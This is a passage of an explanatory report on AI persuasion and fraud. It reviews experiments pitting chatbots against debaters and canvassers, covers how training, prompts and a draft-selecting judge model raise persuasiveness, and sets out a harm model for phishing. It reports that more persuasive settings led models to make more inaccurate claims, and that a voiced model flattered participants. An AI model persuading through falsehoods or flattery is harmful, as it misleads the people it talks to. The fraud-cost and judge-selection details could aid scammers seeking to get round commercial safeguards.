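# AI persuasion, impersonation and social engineering: how to judge the evidence, and what autonomous agents would change

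## What has to be judged, and the terms needed

AI persuasion, impersonation and social engineering are uses of artificial intelligence to influence people's beliefs and decisions. A chatbot can argue for a policy or ask for a donation. Software can copy a company director's voice, which a fraudster can then use to order a payment by telephone. A program can send different letters to thousands of people at once and answer everyone who replies. People did all of these things by post, by telephone and on the doorstep before AI existed, so judging the danger requires an estimate of the harm AI adds to what people would have suffered anyway, not just evidence that AI scams happen.

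### Persuasion, impersonation and social engineering

Persuasion is the broadest of the three terms. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of experiments from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. They divide it into rational persuasion, which is open about its aim and succeeds only if the facts and reasons it offers survive the listener's scrutiny, and manipulation, which bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They treat deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, as a type of manipulation. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it forcibly restricts the person's choices.

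Other researchers draw these distinctions differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that influence one another, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as separate processes, partly because a deceiver needs skills that an honest advocate does not, such as knowing what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, reports that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. This dispute matters less for reading experiments, because most of them measure only whether people changed their minds or behaviour, and honest and dishonest talk can produce the same result.

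Persuasion can be honest. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI system asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and was instructed to share concrete facts about what donations achieve. Some would object that the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but nobody was defrauded. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, makes the same point about elections. Candidates win votes by mass persuasion, and a chatbot that changed votes with accurate information and reasonable arguments would not obviously do harm. The size of a persuasive effect therefore measures how powerful a system is, and whether that power does harm depends on who uses it and for what.

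Social engineering means deceiving a person into handing over money, information or access. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of the term. The narrow ones cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. The wider one, which fits modern fraud better, also covers unauthorised access and fraud, and describes the attacker associating with the victim to win their confidence. Phishing is the most common digital form. NIST describes it as the use of authentic-looking but bogus emails to request information or lead people to a fake website. Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to one recipient.

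Impersonation means posing as someone else, whether a particular person or an organisation such as a bank. It is a technique often used for social engineering, which is defined by its purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and other people who sent smaller sums to impostors they took for a loved one. Each can also occur without the other. A comedian can copy a politician's voice for a joke, and a swindler can sell worthless shares under their own name. A romance-baiting scam combines impersonation, persuasion and social engineering. The fraudster adopts a false identity, spends weeks building an emotional bond through conversation, and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

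### The systems involved

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. It is the part of a chatbot that writes the replies, and it can also write a campaign leaflet or a phishing email.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, images or video in which people appear to say or do things they did not, so a voice clone is one kind of deepfake when the person it imitates did not say the words.

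An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools and memory. Unlike a chatbot, which responds when a user asks something, an agent might look up a target, write to them, wait two days, and write again based on their reply.

### Calculating the harm

A simple multiplication brings the evidence together:

**expected harm = attempts × share of people reached × share who engage × share who comply × loss per success**

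An attempt is one message sent or one call placed. It reaches a person if they see or hear it. The person engages by replying, clicking or staying on the line, and complies by doing what the attacker wants. The rate for each step is a share of the cases that passed the step before, so the compliance rate is the share of engaged people who comply.

| Factor | Invented value | Left after this step |
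|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 100,000 emails |
| Share reached | 50% | 50,000 readers |
| Share who engage | 4% | 2,000 replies |
| Share who comply | 5% | 100 victims |
| Loss per success | £1,000 | £100,000 lost |

Doubling any one factor doubles the harm. If 10% of those who reply comply instead of 5%, there are 200 victims and the loss is £200,000. The loss is also £200,000 if the fraudster instead sends twice as many emails or finds victims with twice as much to lose. If compliance stays at 5% but a better spam filter lets only one email in 2,000 through, the campaign reaches 50 people, two of them reply, and the expected loss falls to £100. A much more persuasive email that doubled compliance would then raise the expected loss to only £200.

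This is why a study can find strong persuasion in the laboratory while little harm occurs outside it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe a Russian influence operation on Twitter in 2016, before generative AI. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, although the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure. Covert persuasion that uses AI has also proved weak so far in ordinary use.

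The number of attempts depends on what each one costs the attacker. In the invented campaign, each email brings in £1 on average, if the fraudster keeps everything the victims lose. If a person needed £2 worth of working time to write each email, the campaign would lose money and a sensible fraudster would not run it. If a language model cuts the cost to 10p, each email makes an average profit of 90p. Attempts can then go from none to 100,000 without the emails becoming any more convincing. However, the fraudster has to cover the cost of the whole attempt, not just the writing. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and AI that only writes faster does not reduce that cost.

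Published risk models use similar arithmetic. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing by amateurs. They combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. In their models, an attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies attack volume by probability of success and by harm per successful attack. For persuasion and fraud, it is worth splitting the probability of success into reach, engagement and compliance, because studies in this field usually measure only one of the three.

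The inputs are hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how much AI would change each factor, the answers varied far more for quantities, such as attempts and damage, than for probabilities. This is unsurprising, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attempts has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues also had no standard test of AI skill at social engineering, so they had to infer it from tests of hacking. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

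The factors also affect one another. A fraudster who sends ten times as many emails may trigger the filters and reach a smaller share of people, and one who targets richer victims may find them more careful. For an attempt to sway an election, the last factor is a changed vote or opinion, neither of which has an agreed monetary value. The multiplication is most useful for showing which factor a piece of evidence bears on and which ones it leaves unmeasured.

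### Reading an experiment

People who answer the same question twice may give different answers, even if nobody has tried to persuade them in between. Experimenters therefore need a control group of comparable participants who either get no persuasion or have a conversation about something unrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group talk to an AI system about a non-political topic. If support for a policy rises by 3 points among people who chatted about holidays and by 8 points among people who heard arguments for the policy, the persuasive effect is 5 points.

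Those points are percentage points (pp). If the share of employees who click on a phishing link rises from 10% to 15%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, which is also a 50% relative increase. Many persuasion studies instead measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average. An average shift of 5 points on such a scale can mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not show that 5% of people changed sides.

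Comparing studies that use different scales requires a common unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group. Suppose answers about a tax have an SD of 25 on a 0–100 scale. A shift of 5 points is then 0.2 SD. If another study asks about the same tax on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, an equally large effect is a shift of 0.3 points.

Every study also samples a limited number of people, so its result contains some luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved attitudes 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, with an interval from 6.7 to 9.7. Zero is well outside that range, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. When they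 coached expert debaters, they measured a gain of 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That range includes zero, so the coaching may have helped a little or done nothing. The interval accounts only for luck in sampling, not for differences between the participants and the people a real campaign or fraudster would approach.

### Compared with what?

An effect is a difference between two situations, and the experimenter chooses which one serves as the baseline. Tappin compares this with testing medicines, where the same drug can look beneficial against a placebo and useless against the treatment patients already receive. For AI, three comparisons are worth making, and each subtracts a different baseline.

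Comparing AI with nothing shows whether it has any effect, and usually gives the largest number. Comparing it with a skilled human shows whether a machine could take over the work of a canvasser or a telephone fraudster, and in text conversations AI now out-persuades even experts. The third comparison is with the older tool that AI would replace, such as a leaflet, a video advertisement or a standard phishing email. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written political propaganda moved agreement by 21.2 points compared with no propaganda, about 2 points less than the 23 points for real covert propaganda written by people.

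A study's choice of comparison may be apparent only from the design of its control group. Akbulut and colleagues tested 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the control group information cards that favoured one option, as the chatbot did. Their results therefore measure the effect of a slanted conversation relative to slanted reading, not relative to no information. Tappin reports that chatbots' advantage shrinks when the alternative is written text, and that the evidence is mixed when the alternative is a video advertisement.

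The right comparison for judging danger is what would have happened without the AI. If a gang replaces its callers with software, the callers are the baseline. Even if the software only matches the callers' compliance rate, harm could still grow, because cheaper calls mean more calls. If the gang would never have found it worthwhile to contact a particular pensioner, the baseline for that pensioner is no call. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the increase in risk over what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

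The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. It bans manipulative techniques that lead people into significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken, but according to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to. Defining it requires descriptive evidence about which conversations, advertisements and frauds AI is replacing, for whom and how often. Hackenburg and colleagues list gathering that evidence among the work still to do.

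## Comparing AI with human persuaders

The main evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four. Before collecting data, they planned their main analyses and filed them with the study designs, which makes it harder to pick the most impressive of several possible results afterwards.

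### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a stranger, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The two sides took turns, participants could leave after the second exchange, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject instead. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade mainly by providing information.

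The choice of human opponents matters as much as the choice of control group. Beating a randomly chosen online worker proves little, because that person may be neither good at arguing nor trying very hard. Hackenburg and colleagues started with such workers, offering the most persuasive tenth a £10 bonus, and then recruited three stronger groups. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted for the policies they expected to argue best, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. Finally, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

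| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect over control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

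The four best performers in each of the stronger groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus of around £8 per conversation, which increased the better they did relative to AI.

AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Its smallest lead was over the debaters, and even that has a 95% interval well above zero (3.1 to 6.1). The task seems to reward skill, since debaters moved people nearly twice as far as random workers did. The canvassers' result is harder to interpret because canvassing is mostly spoken, and these canvassers had neither paid research time nor practice on the platform. Typing to strangers may have hidden part of their ability.

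Averages could also hide a few people who are more persuasive than AI. The researchers therefore estimated how persuasive individuals were in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. Most people held too few conversations for a precise measurement, so the researchers adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly higher than AI's, but about 16 of the 318 would be expected to be so by chance even if everyone were only as persuasive as AI.

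AI's lead was largest among people who initially opposed the policy. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up. People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of the difference.

Older research gave a less clear answer. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a review that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average, though results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Newer models in live conversation do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The models outperformed standard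 campaign advertisements, though some did much better than others. This supports the finding that current AI persuades well, but an advertisement is easier to outperform than a human debater because it can't respond to what people say.

### Why AI had the advantage

To find the cause of the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to make the humans more persuasive. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation.

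The coached debaters wrote messages 19% longer, with 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect of 9.7 points was the highest of any human group, but the improvement on their own earlier performance was small enough to be luck. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards. (The first figure is larger than the 4.6 in the table because the table compares every group with AI's average over three experiments.)

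The researchers then made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write roughly as much as a debater. Normally, the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers randomly assigned participants to the restricted or normal AI, so the 4.2-point difference between the two is good evidence that speed and length together produced the AI's lead.

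The platform's rules may have widened that gap in output. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and people could not begin typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with prepared answers would be faster.

Length and speed probably matter because they let a persuader make more factual claims. The researchers used an automated system to pick out factual claims and check them by searching the web. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Claim density, the number of checkable claims per conversation, predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders (R² = 0.89). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had already linked information to persuasion across 19 models in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial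 intelligence*, so the newer experiments tested an existing idea.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and counting only the accurate ones predicted persuasion less well (R² of 0.75) than counting all of them. Participants were poor at spotting inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The slowed AI's ratings fit the same explanation. Participants rated it about 12 points lower than the normal AI on its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, but the gap was only about half as large for feeling understood and for enjoyment.

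The evidence for claim density is still weaker than the evidence for speed and length, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant. The R² also describes 13 group averages, which smooth out most of the differences between individuals, so it does not mean that claims explain 89% of why some people changed their minds and others did not. The comparison between the debaters and the slowed AI also fits badly. The coaching figures imply that the debaters ended up making between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them, so the humans must have had some other strength that made up for it. Where more claims did go with more persuasion, there are several possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person,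 or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

A rival explanation is that persuasion depends on whether listeners think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They tended to think that an AI's position was fixed, so there was little point in trying to change it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants what they were talking to, but 294 words in under a second is a strong hint that it was an AI, and participants rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human. Slowing the AI may therefore have encouraged people to argue back, as well as cutting the number of claims. Listeners' beliefs cannot be the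 whole explanation, because claim density also predicted which human persuaders did best.

### From opinions to actions

People can say they agree with a policy without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments.

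Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI 21.3 pence more. AI's lead was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Out of every 100 people, AI persuaded 6 more to donate than the canvassers did, but the larger difference was in how much each donor gave, which was about 13 pence more with AI. The donations were real, though participants had only just received the money from the researchers. The result therefore doesn't show whether AI would have the same advantage when asking for someone's savings.

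The experiment gives little indication of why the AI raised more. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven of the techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to helping people plan what they would do. Because the ratings were higher for every technique, they may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

Claim density fits the results on opinions well, but it does not seem to explain whether people act. Several of the same researchers ran two other experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 people in Britain. AI systems tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address, which went to the petition's website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points over a control group, but the researchers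 found no sign that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Providing information was especially effective at changing attitudes but not especially effective at changing behaviour.

The second of those experiments compared eight approaches to getting people to act, including trying to provoke moral outrage, securing a series of growing commitments, having people plan when and where they would act, and giving them facts. All eight raised the number of signatures by similar amounts. Hackenburg and colleagues took the fact-based strategy for their donation experiment from this work.

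Fraud depends on whether the victim pays, so an experiment that measures only opinions is a poor guide to it. The donation and petition results are a better guide because they measure what people did after talking with an AI. But participants gave only pennies or a signature, and the causes were real.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated their policies again, after a median of ten months.

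| | Straight after the conversation (pp) | At follow-up (pp) | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

AI's effect had shrunk by about six sevenths, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so it deserves a little less confidence than the original results, although people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans.

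How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's purpose. If a campaign talked to voters only once, ten months before an election, little of the effect would remain on polling day. Fading doesn't matter to a fraudster who needs a single bank transfer the same day. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, and people who use a chatbot every day could have many of them.

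The follow-up also helps answer a standard objection to persuasion experiments, that participants guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. Such participants might raise their rating after hearing arguments for a policy without believing any of them. But it is hard to see why they would still do so ten months later, and harder to see why they would do so more for an AI partner than a human one. At least some of the change in opinion was therefore real. The follow-up cannot show how much, because the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points could have happened because people forgot the arguments or because part of the original shift was politeness.

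### When the AI speaks

All of these conversations took place in text, where AI has the advantage of writing almost instantly, but much of that advantage disappears in speech. At an ordinary speaking pace, around 150 words a minute, the AI's average message would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen for that long without interrupting. If AI leads in text because it gives more information, its lead should shrink in spoken conversation.

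Experiments in 2026 showed that spoken AI can change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their own views without talking to anyone. The researchers told the AI which side to take but did not tell it to persuade.

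On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other. When it had no assigned side, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The largest shift is equivalent to nearly 10 points on a 0–100 scale, not far below the effect of AI in text, but the topic, model and instructions all differed.

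The difference between the two sides is consistent with information being important to persuasion. The AI introduced facts or examples in 98% of conversations when it argued "not far enough" and 88% when it argued "too far". It also changed the subject more than twice as often when it argued "too far". Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's own leanings made one side easier for it to argue, but they accept that there may be fewer good arguments for the other side. They also found that the AI flattered or accommodated nearly everyone. The people it treated this way felt more persuaded, but their opinions did not change more, so asking people whether an AI persuaded them is a bad way to measure whether it did.

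In a much smaller test with a similar result, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had 24 people talk aloud with GPT-5 while reading a transcript on screen. Their opinions moved more than those of a control group, but the sample was too small to show whether speech worked better or worse than text. The paper's more useful finding comes from asking participants for their opinion after every message. The opinions of 44 people barely moved, by about 4 points on average, while those of another 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. An average effect may therefore describe hardly anyone. If persuasion elsewhere is similarly uneven, a fraudster who can find the responsive half will do much better than the average suggests.

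None of this shows whether AI is more persuasive than people by voice, because neither experiment included a human persuader. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), participants who argued with an AI aloud used more words and covered a wider range of ideas than those who typed, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Skilled human persuaders may also gain from speech, through rapport and tone. That gain may be small, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and better listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. An experiment comparing an AI voice with an experienced human caller would be more useful for judging telephone fraud than another experiment in text.

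### Strangers and paid volunteers

The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they addressed. Outside the laboratory, many attempts to change someone's mind come from a friend, a relative or a doctor, and trust may matter more than 37 claims. An AI that out-persuades a champion debater could still be less persuasive than someone the listener trusts. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and changing what people want. A 14-minute argument about policy tests only a small part of that. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better than debaters.

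The most serious problem is that the researchers paid people to take part. Participants earned about £12 an hour, expected a conversation and had a reason to stay. This was true whether they talked to a person or an AI, but it may still have increased AI's lead, which came from long messages full of claims that work only on someone who reads them. A paid participant will probably read 294 words about planning policy, but a person who gets the same message while waiting for a bus may stop after the first line. The debater's 54 words could then be just as persuasive.

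The follow-up does not resolve this objection, because it used the same volunteers. AI's lead held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it does not depend on one unusual kind of participant or on experience with the task. But everyone in those subgroups had chosen to take part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued its case whenever the subject came up shifted opinion by 0.034 SD over eight weeks, compared with 0.36 SD for a single openly persuasive conversation.

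## Testing whether training, prompts and personal data make AI more persuasive

The contest with human debaters tested finished AI systems, and the only features of the AI that researchers varied were its speed and message length. Someone who wanted a more persuasive system could also retrain it, change its instructions, or tell it about the person it is talking to. These options differ in cost and difficulty, so it matters how much more persuasive each one makes the system.

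### Changing one feature at a time

Reading successful conversations is a poor way to find out what makes an AI system persuasive. If the system tends to compliment people who already agree with it, compliments will look persuasive even if they do nothing. A referee raised this problem in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a draft study of election chatbots, and asked for experiments that assigned strategies at random. If a coin toss decides whether the AI is instructed to tell stories, the two groups of listeners will be alike on average, so the instructions are the likely cause of any clear difference in how much their opinions change.

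*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. They had much the same design as the contest with debaters but ran earlier, between December 2024 and May 2025. British adults talked by text with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and the conversations covered 707 issues. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose the persuasion strategy and whether to give the model personal data. They could then compare all the conversations with personal data to all those without it, across many models and strategies.

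The study collected 76,977 responses. These came from 42,357 different people, according to the paper's methods section, because some took part more than once. The paper gives 76,977 as the number of participants, and commentators such as Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, repeat it as a number of people.

### Training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to be persuasive. They first trained open models, which anyone can modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This had no detectable effect.

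The second method used a separate AI system as a judge. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the judge selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This method did not train the persuader, so the gain came entirely from choosing among its drafts.

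| Change | Effect without it (pp) | Gain (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge added to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Judge added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. These gains are relative, so they sound larger than they are. An AI told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points, and a 27% increase adds about 2.3 points, for a total of 10.6. The 51% gain appears to come from Llama3.1-8B, the smallest model the researchers trained in this way, whose effect rose from about 6 to 9 points according to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. Commercial models gained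 much less from having a judge choose among their drafts, possibly because the drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

The 27% came from telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence, which worked best of the eight strategies. Two techniques that human campaigners use, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. Deep canvassing means drawing out a person's views at length before arguing, and moral reframing means tying a policy to the listener's own values. Both may still work well for human campaigners, since listeners may not believe that an AI sympathises with them.

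Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Among commercial models, whose makers train them in different ways, size made no reliable difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from using 100 times as much computing power. A routine product update can change how persuasive a chatbot is, so an old test result may not apply to a new version with the same name.

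With the judge's help, Llama3.1-8B was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. This is a reasonable worry, but developing their method took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and the judge was a commercial model that they trained through OpenAI's service. A group without those resources would have to copy someone else's judge or find a substitute.

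To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of features was predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who were initially opposed, the averages were 26.1 and 15.2 points.

### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues had an automated fact-checker score 466,769 of the AI's claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. On a sample, the automated scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

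However, the changes that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Adding the judge to open models lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were mostly a by-product of making more claims, not that they persuaded better than facts. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make up information, and its persuasiveness did not rise, but this test was weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result is still consistent with the later contest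 with human persuaders, in which true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

When instructed to use information, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. A model that has to produce so many claims in a few minutes may run out of relevant facts it can state reliably and start producing less reliable claims, though the researchers did not test this explanation. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conversations.

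The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may be avoidable. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. A persuader who cared about accuracy could also have each claim checked before sending it, but a fraudster has no reason to do so, and listeners are poor at noticing the errors.

### Comparing models

Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction to use information. In August 2025, they had 12,988 Americans talk to one of four models, see an advertisement or receive no persuasion. In November, another 6,157 talked to one of four models, three of them new, or were in a control group. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper university tuition for illegal immigrants.

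The researchers measured the share of people who took the AI's side, so these results are not comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale. On immigration, conversations with AI raised that share by 20.3 percentage points, and a real campaigner's video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation contained about 600 words from the AI, so some of the difference may come from the extra time and content. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers took their figure for the video from an earlier study.

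The November experiment gave this ranking:

| Model | Overall effect (pp) | Told only to persuade (pp) | Told to use information (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

On average, Claude had the largest effect and Grok the smallest in both experiments, but the order depended on the instructions. GPT-5 had a larger effect than Claude when told only to persuade, but the smallest effect of any model when told to use information. Many of the gaps in the table could be luck, because the effects varied a lot between the two subjects and between arguing for and against. The drop for GPT is more believable because it also appeared in the August experiment with an older model, GPT-4.1, whose effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points, and that estimate was more precise.

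So the 27% gain from the first study does not apply to every model. Testing a model with only one set of instructions can also badly underestimate how persuasive it is. Anyone assessing a new model needs to try several sets, since a campaign or a fraudster would do the same. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may rank differently.

Chen and colleagues also looked for an explanation in 4,790 of the conversations. People's views shifted most when the AI urged them to act, for example by contacting a representative, and GPT-5 did this most when it had no instruction to use information. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. But the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and an AI may well suggest action mainly to people who already seem convinced. The referee raised the same problem about the election study.

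### Changing people's preferred candidate

Views about a famous politician should be harder to shift than views about a policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that election study, tested this during real campaigns. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

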